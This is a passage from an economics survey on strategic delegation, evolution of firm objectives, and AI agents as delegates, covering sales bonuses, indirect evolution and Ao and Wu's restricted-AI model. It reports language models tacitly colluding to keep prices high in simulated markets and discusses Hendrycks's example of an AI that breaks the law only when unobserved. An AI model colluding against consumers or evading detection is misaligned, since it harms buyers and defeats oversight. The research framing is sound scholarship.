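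The comparison depends on knowing which industries have strategic substitutes, which nobody can observe directly. Bloomfield's main method, developed by Kedia, tests whether a firm gains less from expanding when its rivals are selling more. If so, the industry counts as quantity-setting. The thesis also uses two cruder methods. One classifies an industry as quantity-setting if it has a lot of plant and equipment relative to its assets, since such firms can't quickly change what they produce. The other classifies it that way if firms spend little on either advertising or research, since their products are then less likely to be distinct.

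The three methods classify only 21 of the 48 industries in Bloomfield's table the same way. Steel, for example, is price-setting by the main method but quantity-setting by the other two, while banking is quantity-setting by all but the equipment method. Bloomfield argues that the results are credible because they appear under all three methods, and the two cruder ones are unrelated to each other and so unlikely to share the same flaw. This is reasonable, but the equipment method is also only weakly correlated with the main one (0.12 across the sample), so at least one of the two must misclassify many firms.

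The thesis's summary statistics imply that about 40% of the observations from price-setting industries involved revenue pay, compared with about 24% from quantity-setting ones. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with Kedia's finding. Even in quantity-setting industries, only about 21% of the larger firms with complete data had revenue pay in 2006. The rule seems to have given some firms a strategic reason to reward revenue, but most revenue pay must exist for other reasons.

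### Other reasons to reward revenue

Economists usually explain pay through agency theory, as a way of getting effort from managers whose work owners can't fully observe. In *Compensation Disclosures and Strategic Commitment* (2021), a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Bloomfield accepts that this explains much, but not all, of pay. Revenue can be a good measure of effort if costs swing for reasons outside the manager's control. It can also give owners information that profit doesn't. Liu, Srivastava and Yin (2023), in *Alignment between Compensation-Contracting and Value-Relevance Roles of Revenues*, found that firms use revenue in executive pay when it provides more information about the company's value than earnings alone. A firm could use revenue for this reason even if no rival read the contract.

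Bloomfield checked whether agency theory could explain the change after 2006. If costs had suddenly become harder to control, for instance, boards would probably also have changed how much of an executive's pay was at risk. Bloomfield found no such change among large firms that compete on quantity. These firms also didn't change their use of earnings or cash-flow targets in the same way, though they might have if the rule had simply pushed boards towards fixed formulas. These checks rule out the simplest alternatives, but not a reason specific to revenue, such as boards of large companies finding revenue targets easier to defend in public.

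Later work gives firmer support to the link between pay and aggressive behaviour. Bloomfield (2023), in *Performance Pay Plans, Power and Product Prices*, used shop prices for about 300,000 products from more than a hundred large manufacturers. A company like Colgate-Palmolive may dominate one product category and be a minor seller in another under the same chief executive and pay contract, so Bloomfield could compare prices across categories within one company at one time. When the chief executive's pay depended on sales or on beating rivals' accounting profits, firms cut prices in the categories where they had large market shares.

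A firm's prices fell soon after it began comparing its profits with its rivals', but only gradually after it adopted sales-based pay. Bloomfield suggests that sales-based pay may work through investment in capacity, which takes time. Pay linked to rivals' share prices had little effect on shop prices, perhaps because discounting soap lowers a competitor's share price only indirectly.

These results show that contracts can change prices, but not that boards choose them for that purpose. Companies that make packaged goods mostly compete on price, so their owners should want managers who compete less aggressively. The share of firms that judge chief executives against peers rose from about 11% in 2006 to 29% in 2019, and Bloomfield attributes much of the growth to pressure from pay consultants and the firms that advise shareholders on voting. The usual justification is that such comparisons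 filter out luck that affects the whole industry. If that is why boards use them, lower prices may be a side effect that owners would rather avoid.

Ritz found explicit bonuses for market share in car making and investment banking, where managers watch the league tables closely. On this account, the big discounts that squeezed US carmakers' profits resulted from how the companies paid their managers. That is consistent with the owners' dilemma, but also with boards having set the wrong target.

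### Language models as delegates

Software might fit the theory better than people do, since it has no salary to protect and no obvious reason to resent a rival. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) let language models run firms in simulated markets, where each model chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. The models received their own past decisions, total output, prices and profits, but not the formulas behind them, so they had to learn from the results.

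The models did well against programs that always played the Nash equilibrium or always played the best reply to recent results. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, consistently made near-optimal choices. When the models faced each other, however, they produced less than the Nash equilibrium quantity and kept prices high without communicating, sometimes at twice the equilibrium price. (The paper's abstract says 200% above the equilibrium price, but the main text says 200% of it.) Poor judgement probably doesn't explain this, because the same models chose well against the programs, and their investment decisions stayed close to optimal even while their output was far too low.

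Nobody in this experiment set the models' objectives strategically, so it isn't a direct test of delegation. But it undermines an assumption shared by every delegation model in the earlier sections, that a delegate plays its best reply given its objective. The models in the experiment played close to a best reply against some opponents but not others. If a rival's behaviour also depends on who it thinks it is playing, an owner can't work out the right bonus from the rival's costs and demand alone.

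In the quantity example, if two models both settle on 15 units, each firm earns 450. A would earn the same by committing to 30 units against a rival that plays best replies, so A's owner gains nothing from a sales bonus if it leads B's model to abandon the low output and play best replies. If B's model stays at 15 units, A's owner can earn 506 by having A make 22.5. The bonus is worth offering only if B's model is slow to notice or unwilling to respond, and the standard theory doesn't cover either case. Potters and Yang's human agents posed much the same problem when they cooperated without any reward for it.

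Deshpande and Jacobson also found that prices returned to the competitive level when the few largest firms had to play best replies, and they suggest this requirement as a form of regulation. It might work, but it would also create the predictable rivals that make strategic delegation profitable. A competitor could commit to a high output, knowing that the regulated firms would have to cut back.

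Bargaining experiments show more directly what happens when an owner changes a model's objective. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how strong demand was and the seller didn't. Delay cost both sides money, and each model's prompt set how patient it should be. An owner could therefore tell the model to be more or less patient than the owner is, just as an owner who wants profit can give a manager a bonus for sales.

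The prompt had a large effect on how the two sides split the gains. Prompted patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu could explain. But sellers who told their models to act less patient than the sellers really were didn't gain on average with any of the models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also varies only one side's patience while keeping the other side fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if both owners chose their prompts strategically, which is what produced the dilemma over sales bonuses.

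The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but took nearly three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay wasted 21 to 34% of the available gains. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money in 19.2% of cases, while the stronger ones almost never did. Which side got the better deal depended more on the model's developer than on its general ability. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's.

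An owner who picks an AI supplier thus also picks a bargaining style, perhaps without knowing it. The differences between developers' models are as large as many effects that economists would expect from a carefully designed contract. However, an owner can run a model against likely opponents thousands of times before using it, which is hardly possible with a chief executive. The owner could then measure how the models respond to each other instead of assuming best replies, but the measurements would hold only until the rival changed its model.

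## Whether firms with other objectives survive market selection

Owners can benefit from strategic delegation without understanding it. A board might tie managers' pay to revenue on a consultant's advice, and if the firm prospers, other boards may copy the scheme without knowing why it worked. So competition could spread profitable objectives even among owners who misjudge how rivals will react, as many did in the experiments.

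The classic as-if argument uses market selection to show that surviving firms maximise profit. It assumes that more profitable firms grow at the expense of less profitable ones, and that a firm earns most when its decision-makers aim for profit. Strategic delegation contradicts the second assumption. In the quantity example, a firm whose manager gets a bonus of 12 per unit earns 448 against a profit-maximising rival, compared with 400 if its manager also maximised profit.

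The first premise also becomes harder to apply, because a firm's profit depends on which other firms are in the market. In the example, a profit maximiser earns 400 against another profit maximiser but only 256 once its rival adopts the bonus. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* makes a similar point about whole economies. Profitable firms would grow and unprofitable ones would shrink if conditions stayed the same, but prices change as this happens.

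### Absolute and relative profit

"More profitable" can mean that a firm earns more than it would have with another objective, or more than its rival. The table shows both comparisons when A's owner changes the manager's objective and B's manager still maximises profit.

| How the firms compete | What A's owner does | A earns | B earns | Each earned before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Pays 12 per unit | 448 | 256 | 400 |
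| Quantities | Charges 12 per unit | 288 | 576 | 400 |
| Prices (coffee) | Pays 0.55 per unit | 31.56 | 30.85 | 32 |
| Prices (coffee) | Charges 0.55 per unit | 32.14 | 33.17 | 32 |

A sales bonus leaves firm A with more profit than firm B, and a charge on sales leaves it with less, whether the firms compete on quantity or price. When they compete on quantity, the bonus also raises A's own profit and the charge lowers it. When they compete on price, the charge raises A's profit but raises B's by more, while the bonus lowers A's profit but lowers B's by more.

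The relevant comparison depends on what the firms need to survive. An investor choosing among companies in many industries will compare A's 32.14 with the 32 that similar firms earn elsewhere, and will slightly prefer A, the restrained firm. But if A and B are bidding for the same engineers, or the richer firm can buy the other, A is at a disadvantage because B earns 33.17.

Firms also have to cover their overheads. Suppose these are 300 for each firm in the quantity example. If only A has the bonus, A covers them easily, but B earns only 256 and has to close. A is then a monopolist whose manager makes 36 units instead of the ideal 30, so it earns 864 instead of 900. The bonus still deters entry, because the most a new entrant could earn against it is 288, which is less than the overheads. If A and B had both adopted the bonus at the start, each would have earned 288 and neither could have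 survived. An objective that always outperforms profit maximisation in direct competition can therefore still make an industry unprofitable if every firm adopts it.

### Winning by hurting rivals more

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's conclusion can fail even if rivals don't react. A firm with market power can give up some profit in a way that reduces its competitors' profits by more. This makes it less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

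In the quantity example, both firms start at 20 units and earn 400. If A makes 21, the price falls to 19, which reduces A's profit by 1 to 399 and B's by 20 to 380. If B copies the more successful firm, both make 21 and earn 378, and the next firm to expand gets ahead in the same way.

The process stops only when each firm makes 30 units and the price is zero. Both firms receive the same price per unit, so whichever sells more earns more as long as the price is above cost. At 30 units each, a firm can raise its profit only by cutting output, which leaves it earning less than its rival. If it cut back to 29, the price would rise to 1 and it would earn 29, while its rival would earn 30.

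In the coffee example, the same pressure lowers both prices from 4 to 3, and each firm earns 27. The price stays above cost because the products differ, so undercutting takes fewer of the rival's customers than it would if they were identical. If one firm raised its price to 3.75, it would earn 28.1, but its rival would earn 29.3.

This pressure to harm rivals weakens if a firm competes for survival with many others but can hurt only a few of them. Schaffer's *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (1988) extended the biological concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy to such cases. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone follows it, a newcomer can't do better by doing something else. In a finite population, the stable behaviour is partly spiteful because harming an opponent improves a player's position relative to everyone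 else. This effect disappears in an infinite population whose members meet in pairs.

Suppose *N* firms meet one another in separate two-firm markets like the one in the example, and selection compares each firm's profit with the average profit of the rest. Only one of the other *N* − 1 firms is the current opponent, so a firm does best by maximizing its own profit minus 1/(*N* − 1) of that opponent's profit. Each firm then produces 60/(3 − 1/(*N* − 1)) units, which is 30 with two firms, 24 with three and 20.7 with eleven. As the number of firms grows, output approaches the ordinary Cournot level of 20. If all the firms sell in one market instead, each can hurt all the others at once, and the price falls to zero however many firms there are.

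The firms in these examples have fixed outputs or prices. In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1999) studied players who can respond to each other, some of whom want only profit and some of whom also want to beat the average. They proved that, in a broad class of games including standard quantity and price competition, players who also want to beat the average earn more than those who want only profit. For instance, suppose A's manager maximises A's profit minus a third of B's, and B's manager maximises B's profit. A then earns 432 and B 324 in the quantity example, and A earns 31.4 and B 30.6 in the coffee example.

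Koçkesen and colleagues infer that where firms enter and leave an industry according to profitability, firms that care about beating rivals will thrive at the expense of profit maximisers. But in the coffee example, A beats B and would still have earned more (32) by maximising profit, so an investor with money in many such markets would prefer a firm that does not care about beating rivals. A player who cares about winning can also earn less than its rival. In a game of chicken, where each side wants to stand firm only if the other gives way, there is an equilibrium in which that player gives way and earns a third as much as the other.

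### Letting profit choose the objective

In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, each firm has an objective rather than a fixed output, and pursues it intelligently, taking its rival into account. The two firms' objectives determine their actions, and therefore their profits. Objectives that earn higher profits become more common because the firms that hold them grow or because other firms imitate them. Aiming for profit gives a firm no built-in advantage, since its success depends on the profit it earns, whatever its objective.

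Dufwenberg and Güth (1997), in *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, applied this to two sellers who may care about sales as well as profit. Each seller's objective is its profit plus β for every unit sold, and each can see the other's β. Cost rises with output: making *x* units costs ½*cx*², plus a fixed amount. Scaled up to the quantity example, where the first unit could sell for 60, the only evolutionarily stable concern for sales is

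β = 60/(5 + 5*c* + *c*²).

As *c* approaches zero, β approaches 12, the bonus that two profit-seeking owners chose in the incentive equilibrium. When *c* is 1, β is about 5.5 and each firm produces 16.4 units, compared with the 15 it would produce if both maximised profit. The concern for sales disappears only when costs rise extremely steeply.

The match at 12 suggests revising the as-if argument. The surviving firms look as if a profit-seeking owner had chosen each manager's objective, even though the managers themselves don't behave as if they maximised profit. As in the owners' dilemma, both firms end up with less profit, here 288 each instead of 400, because at every step of selection the firm with the better objective gains partly at its rival's expense.

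Dufwenberg and Güth concluded instead that evolution makes the market more competitive while delegation leaves it at the ordinary Cournot outcome. The difference comes from the contracts they assumed. In Fershtman and Judd's model, managers care about profit and so respond to the rival. Dufwenberg and Güth's agents receive a payment per unit and bear the production costs themselves, so each produces until the next unit costs more than the payment, whatever the rival produces. The payment therefore in effect fixes the agent's output.

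The claim that the result still holds if agents also receive a share of revenue seems too strong. An agent with a share of revenue cuts output when the rival expands, so the rival's owner again has a reason to push for higher output. The Cournot outcome holds only if both owners set the share at zero.

### Which objectives spread

An evolutionarily stable objective can resist newcomers once every firm has it, but stability doesn't show that a mixed population would ever reach that point. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) works out where mixed populations end up in a wide class of games.

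Suppose that a large population of firms starts with every bonus from 0 to 30 and meets at random in two-firm markets, where each firm can see the other's bonus. The most profitable reply to a bonus of *y* is 15 − *y*/4, which lies between 7.5 and 15. A firm with a bonus below 7.5 therefore earns less than a firm with exactly 7.5, whichever opponent it meets, and a firm with a bonus above 15 likewise earns less than one with exactly 15. Both groups dwindle, including profit maximisers, whose bonus is zero. Once these firms are rare, the most profitable reply lies between 11.25 and about 13.1, so more bonuses die out, and the range closes in on 12. Heifetz and colleagues proved that this happens under any smooth process in which objectives that earn higher average profits spread faster.

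Their own application replaces bonuses with managers who misjudge demand. With quantity competition between nearly identical products, managers who overestimate the price by almost 12 take over. Optimists also take over with price competition. In the coffee example, their error has the same effect as a charge of 0.55 per unit, because a manager who expects too many customers sets too high a price. Optimism thus makes a firm aggressive when firms compete on quantity but restrained when they compete on price.

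A small departure from profit maximisation has almost no direct effect on a firm's profit, so its success depends on whether the rival's reaction helps the firm, as it does in both cases. *What to maximize if you must* (2007), a companion paper by the same three economists, showed that in almost every game, for almost any way of distorting a player's aims, some degree of distortion raises the player's actual payoff. Selection therefore won't remove such distortions, and the population won't converge on maximising actual payoffs.

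Under the theorem, the player can't choose the direction of the distortion that selection favours. In the quantity example, where distortions can range from rewarding sales to penalising them, selection favours some reward and no penalty.

### When rivals can't see the objective

Heifetz and colleagues also let firms see each other's objectives in only some encounters. In the rest, each firm knows only how common each objective is. The table applies their formula to the two examples, treating the product in the quantity example as the limit of increasingly close substitutes.

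| Encounters in which objectives are visible | Evolved bonus per unit (quantities) | Output per firm | Evolved charge per unit (coffee) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 24 | 0.55 | 4.36 |
| Half | 6.3 | 22.1 | 0.27 | 4.18 |
| One in ten | 1.3 | 20.4 | 0.05 | 4.04 |
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 | 4 |

Firms can get the results in the first row without publishing their objectives, as long as they deal with each other for long enough. Suppose A has the bonus of 12, B knows nothing about it, and they take turns replying to each other's last output, starting from 20 units each. A makes 26, B cuts back to 17, A goes up to 27.5 and B comes down to 16.25. They are soon close to 28 and 16, the outputs they would have chosen with full information. This works if objectives change much more slowly than outputs do.

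If objectives stay hidden, a firm that changes its own has no influence on anyone else. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) that only Nash equilibria of the underlying game can then be stable, which in the quantity example means 20 units each. Ao and Wu use the indirect approach to study demand for restricted AI in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026). They report a common conclusion of the literature that hidden preferences and random matching weakly favour those who maximise their own payoff. The advantage is only weak because a manager who makes 20 units out of habit earns just as much as one who calculates. Friedman claimed no more than this, so his argument holds up well when objectives are hidden.

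When objectives are hidden, profit maximisation does well only if selection acts on absolute profit. The results for hidden objectives assume a population so large that hurting one rival makes no difference. Schaffer's mechanism works even when objectives are hidden, because extra output lowers the rival's price whether or not the rival knows why. In a two-firm industry where only the richer firm survives, hiding objectives would therefore not bring profit maximisers back.

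Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed players to have any preferences over the actions that the two sides take, and found that only efficient outcomes can be stable when those preferences are visible. The outcome in which every firm has a bonus of 12 and earns 288 would therefore not be stable. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes the kind of newcomer that could upset it. This newcomer copies the existing firms when it meets them and behaves efficiently when it meets its own kind. In the example, it would make 24 units and earn 288 against an existing firm, and make 15 units and earn 450 against a fellow newcomer. It never does worse than the established firms, and does much better when it meets its own kind. But it has to recognise its own kind and follow a more complicated rule, and the paper suggests that the cost of this complexity may protect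 simpler objectives.

Even rare recognition can unsettle an equilibrium, provided it is certain when it occurs. If newcomers occasionally identify each other and both make 15 units, each gains 50 when this happens and loses nothing otherwise. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this no longer works when the signal identifying newcomers is almost uninformative, however often it arrives. A firm that cuts output to 15 on such a weak signal will often face an ordinary firm that makes 20, and will then earn 375 instead of 400.

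Firms can also profit by faking a visible objective. If a firm appears to have a bonus of 12, its rival makes only 16 units. A firm without the bonus can then secretly make 22 units and earn 484, more than the 448 earned by a firm that really has it. Deception also threatens firms that restrain their output. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) models the ability to deceive and people's preferences as evolving together. Its main result is that an efficient outcome lasts only if the gain from breaking it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. When two firms make 15 units each, either could gain 56.25 by secretly making 22.5, so their restraint would survive only if the effective cost of deception were more than 56.25.

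### Why most of the survivors are aggressive

An aggressive objective can help a firm survive in two ways. It may make the rival retreat, if the firms compete in quantities and the rival learns of the objective. It also hurts the rival directly, which helps whenever the two are competing for survival, even if they compete in prices and the rival doesn't know the firm's objective. A restrained objective directly benefits the rival, so it can help the firm survive only if the rival responds with restraint of its own.

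In the coffee example, restraint can spread only if selection depends on how firms perform across markets. The restrained firm earns 32.14, which is less than its rival's 33.17 but more than the 32 earned by firms in other markets. With four such markets, it earns less than the average of the other seven firms (32.17), but with five it earns slightly more than the average of the other nine (32.13). A much smaller charge would need only three markets. Ordinary luck with costs or demand could easily hide so small an advantage for years. The sales bonus in the quantity example gives a lead of 192 over the rival, which such luck could hardly hide.

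When firms compete on quantity, restraint lowers a firm's profit, both in absolute terms and relative to its rival's, unless restrained firms can recognise each other or customers will pay for restraint. Suppose again that A's owner charges the manager 12 per unit, and that buyers will pay extra for A's product because of this restraint. If they pay 4.3 more per unit, A earns 400, as much as it would without restraint, but its rival still earns more. A matches its rival's profit only when buyers will pay about 6.8 extra, nearly a third of the rival's price.

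## AI agents that cannot take certain actions

In the delegation models, a commitment raises a firm's profit only if it changes what a rival does. It can also help by changing what customers and trading partners do, because people deal more readily with someone who can't cheat them. An AI agent that lacks the ability to cheat could give its user this advantage, as long as the other side knows the agent can't cheat.

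### Conscience and non-profit status

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that a conscience can work this way. Blushing when you lie is embarrassing, but where trust matters, people benefit if others know they blush. Frank was interested in dealings where people do better if they can commit to actions that will look unattractive when the time comes.

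*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) illustrates the idea with a trust game. An investor has €3 and can either keep it or hand it to a trustee. If the investor hands it over, the money doubles to €6, and the trustee decides whether to return €0, €2, €4 or €6. A selfish trustee would return nothing, so the investor keeps the €3 and the trustee gets nothing. But if the investor knows that the trustee has to return €4, the investor hands over the money and ends up with €4, leaving the trustee with €2. The trustee gains from the restriction even without caring about the investor, and the investor can't exploit it because the investor has no further decisions to make after handing over the money.

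The restriction also helps the trustee if investors can choose their partners, since they will pick one who has to pay them back. A commitment to bargain hard is a disadvantage when people can choose their partners, because they would rather deal with someone who accepts low offers.

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) gives a similar explanation of why a selfish person might found a non-profit. In its model, the customer pays first, and the founder then chooses a quality that no court can verify. A non-profit can't distribute its profits, so the founder can enjoy them only as perks, such as better offices or shorter hours. If a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to the founder, saving a dollar on quality gains them only 50 cents, but it hurts their reputation or conscience as much as it would in an ordinary company. The founder therefore skimps less, and customers,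 expecting this, pay more. The paper mentions evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep residents calm.

To make this commitment, the founder has to take perks instead of cash. Non-profit status therefore makes most sense where profits are modest and customers care a lot about quality that a contract can't specify. The commitment fails if the founder can collect the customers' money and then convert to an ordinary company. US law restricts what a converted non-profit can do with its profits, though Glaeser and Shleifer accept that some abuses occur.

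### Choosing an AI that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu study a harder case, in which both sides act at the same time and each can cheat the other. People meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. In the paper's example, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 5.

Some people are selfish and care only about these earnings, so they defect whenever they can. The others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake, as if it were worth an extra 3. That makes it worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by cheating a cooperative partner, so they want to cooperate if their partner will. But nobody can see which type their partner is.

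Suppose first that there is no AI and a share *x* of the population are conditional cooperators. If the others of their type cooperate, a conditional cooperator expects 6*x* from cooperating and 5*x* + (1 − *x*) from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good only if *x* is at least a half. If *x* is 40%, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting is worth 2.6, so everyone defects and earns 1, even though in 16% of meetings both people would like to cooperate.

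Suppose everyone acts through an AI agent. One kind of AI can only cooperate, and the other lets its user choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each person sees which kind their partner has chosen before acting. A conditional cooperator with an unrestricted AI will cooperate with a partner whose AI is restricted, because cooperating is worth 6 to them and defecting is worth 5. A selfish person in the same position will defect and take the 5. When both people have unrestricted AIs, they distrust each other and both defect.

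The first person to adopt the restricted AI gets 6 from every conditional cooperator and 0 from every selfish partner, an average of 6*x*. With an unrestricted AI, that person would get 1 from everyone. A conditional cooperator therefore gains by adopting the restricted AI if *x* is more than one sixth, whereas cooperation without AI required *x* to be at least one half. The threshold is lower because the partner can see the restriction and respond to it, which isn't possible with a private decision to cooperate.

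Not every conditional cooperator adopts the restricted AI, because once some have, the others can keep an unrestricted AI, cooperate safely with the restricted ones and protect themselves against everyone else. When 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, 70% of them (28% of the population) adopt the restricted AI. At that point, each kind of AI is worth 2.4 to them.

*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) criticised Frank, arguing that emotions can serve as commitments in assurance games, where each side wants to cooperate if the other will, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. Ao and Wu's model is largely consistent with this. Two conditional cooperators are really in an assurance game, and the restricted AI assures one of them that the other will cooperate, but it doesn't make a selfish partner behave any better.

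### Why the restricted AI loses its users

Selfish people earn more than conditional cooperators once the restricted AI is available. In the population with 40% conditional cooperators, a selfish person earns 5 from the 28% who use the restricted AI and 1 from everyone else, an average of 2.12. A user of the restricted AI earns 3 from the 40% who are conditional cooperators and nothing from the rest, an average of 1.2. Conditional cooperators with unrestricted AIs earn 1.56.

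A selfish person would have little to gain from also adopting the restricted AI to win the trust of conditional cooperators, because few are left to win over. That person would earn 3 instead of 1 against the 12% of the population who are conditional cooperators with unrestricted AIs, but 3 instead of 5 against the 28% who already use the restricted AI, and nothing instead of 1 against other selfish people.

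Everyone in this population earns more than 1, the amount they would have earned without AI, but selfish members gain the most. Ao and Wu use the indirect evolutionary approach, so the type that earns more becomes more common. The extra satisfaction that conditional cooperators get from cooperating affects their choices but doesn't count as earnings.

| Conditional cooperators | Population using the restricted AI | Average earnings of conditional cooperators | Average earnings of selfish people |
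|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As conditional cooperators become rarer, the restricted AI attracts less cooperation in return, so fewer people want it. When conditional cooperators make up 20% of the population, they earn slightly less than they would have without AI, and some still use the restricted AI only because they value cooperation for its own sake. When their share falls to one sixth, nobody uses it. Everyone then defects and earns 1, so selection stops.

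Ao and Wu call the restricted AI "self-liquidating". Without it, the population with 40% conditional cooperators would have stayed as it was, because conditional cooperators and selfish people would both always defect and so earn the same. With it, people cooperate for a while, but then cooperation disappears and only one sixth of them are still conditional cooperators. A population that starts with more than half conditional cooperators may be able to cooperate without the restricted AI. Once the AI is available, though, selfish people earn more in every equilibrium, so the share of conditional cooperators falls to one sixth in this case too.

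### Poor visibility and occasional loopholes

Ao and Wu then relax the assumption that everyone can see which AI a partner uses. If people can see it only half the time, the first adopter gets 6 from a conditional cooperator only half the time, so adoption pays only if conditional cooperators are more than a third of the population. Adoption therefore disappears sooner, and more conditional cooperators survive. Poor visibility makes the restriction less useful to them, but it also limits the damage. (In the example, the result holds if people see the partner's AI more than a third of the time. Below that other equilibria may exist, though selfish people never earn less than conditional cooperators.)

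In practice, an agent's limits are probably only partly visible to its partners. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" that describes its identity, provider, version and capabilities. As Ao and Wu point out, the card doesn't certify what the agent cannot do. A partner might also recognise a model from its writing style, but less reliably.

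In the second extension, the restriction sometimes fails. Suppose the user of a restricted AI is free to defect 20% of the time, and partners know this figure but can't tell when it happens. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with a restricted AI, because an 80% chance of cooperation is more than the 50% they need. When free, the user of a restricted AI defects against an unrestricted AI and so earns 1 from a selfish partner instead of 0. This makes the restricted AI more attractive, so conditional cooperators now adopt it if they are more than one seventh of the population. It therefore stays in use for longer, and the share of conditional cooperators falls further, to about 14%.

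The loophole helps because Ao and Wu's users can't choose when the restriction fails. If an owner and manager can secretly rewrite the manager's contract, they will do so whenever they gain by it, so the contract is worthless as a commitment. The restriction must also fail fairly rarely, less than a third of the time in the example. If it always failed, the two kinds of AI would be the same.

### Refusing to deal

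In the third extension, people can walk away after seeing their partner's AI. Suppose both earn 0.5 if either does. There is now an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the restricted AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because with an unrestricted AI they would find no partners and earn 0.5 instead of 3. Both types earn 3, so selection no longer works against conditional cooperators.

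However, the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. The original equilibrium still exists when more than one sixth of the population are conditional cooperators. In that equilibrium, exactly one in six users of unrestricted AIs is a conditional cooperator. A conditional cooperator with a restricted AI therefore gets 1 on average from dealing with a user of an unrestricted AI, compared with 0.5 from walking away. Conditional cooperators accept these deals, and selfish users continue to exploit them.

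Refusal can give selfish people an advantage where they would otherwise have had none. Suppose only 10% of the population are conditional cooperators, too few for anyone to adopt the restricted AI in the original model. When people can refuse to deal, there is an equilibrium in which all conditional cooperators adopt it and refuse to deal with selfish people, who keep unrestricted AIs and deal with one another. Conditional cooperators then earn 0.75 on average and selfish people 0.95, because selfish people have far more willing partners. Even with a better outside option, where walking away is worth 2, selfish people can still have an advantage when more than a third of the population are conditional cooperators.

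*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* reaches a more favorable conclusion about refusal. It models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which some players propose an agreement that requires anyone who breaks it to compensate the other side, and refuse to play with those who decline. These players come to dominate the population if agreements are cheap enough to arrange and the compensation is large enough. The agreement protects the player who proposes it because it binds both sides, unlike the restriction on Ao and Wu's AI.

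### Whether an unrestricted AI wins

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, claimed that AI agents with weaker constraints will generally outperform those with stronger ones "because they have more options". He compared an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught breaking it. The second may seldom break the law, but it does better than the first whenever it can break the law without getting caught. According to Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, AIs that gain influence and provide economic value will replace those that act under more constraints.

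Extra options can hurt someone only if they change how that person's partners behave. In the trust game they do, and the trustee earns €2 if bound to return €4 but nothing if free to choose. Hendrycks's argument is strongest when the other side can't tell the two kinds of AI apart, as in his example of an AI that cheats only when nobody can catch it and so looks just like an honest one. Ao and Wu's model likewise implies that a restriction nobody can see exposes its user to exploitation without winning any extra cooperation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether customers and partners will be able to check what an AI can't do.

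Ao and Wu agree with Hendrycks that the restricted AI may lose, but for nearly the opposite reason. In their model, people want the restriction because it wins cooperation, and the restriction disappears because that cooperation enriches the people who exploit it. Human preferences evolve in the model, and AIs become more or less common only as people choose them, whereas Hendrycks expects selection to act on the AIs themselves. Ao and Wu's result therefore doesn't confirm his argument, although their model is the sort of formal model that Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) asked for in response to his paper. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, also found his argument unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian.

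In experiments reviewed in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), people cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other people, and took advantage of agents that they expected to be cooperative. The paper warns that exploitation may become normal if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user. It also reports that people who delegate tend to behave more dishonestly, and prefer agents whose design leaves the dishonesty implicit. This suggests that some users will want an unrestricted AI because it can take actions that a restricted one cannot.

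Other experiments show that delegation can work as a commitment. Han and colleagues describe groups that had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. The groups succeeded more often when their members acted through agents they had chosen or programmed in advance, probably because nobody could react in anger halfway through. But some members gained much more than others, and most said they would rather play for themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found similar reluctance in negotiations. Delegating decisions to an AI also benefited the other parties, but fewer people delegated than would have been best for the group because they didn't like giving up control.

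Hendrycks also makes the point, which is harder to answer, that reciprocity and reputation give a selfish AI a reason to treat people well only while people have something to offer in return. Commitments made to win people's trust likewise lose their value if those people no longer matter as customers or partners.

### From people to firms

A firm that wants only profit is the selfish type in Ao and Wu's model, so it would adopt the restricted AI only if partners could refuse to deal with it. For example, if two profit-seeking firms share confidential data and each can misuse what it receives, the basic model predicts that both will keep their AIs unrestricted. A firm whose owners care about fair dealing might accept the restriction, but it would earn less than the firms that exploit it. It might also disappear sooner than a cooperative person would, because firms can grow, shrink and copy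 one another quickly.

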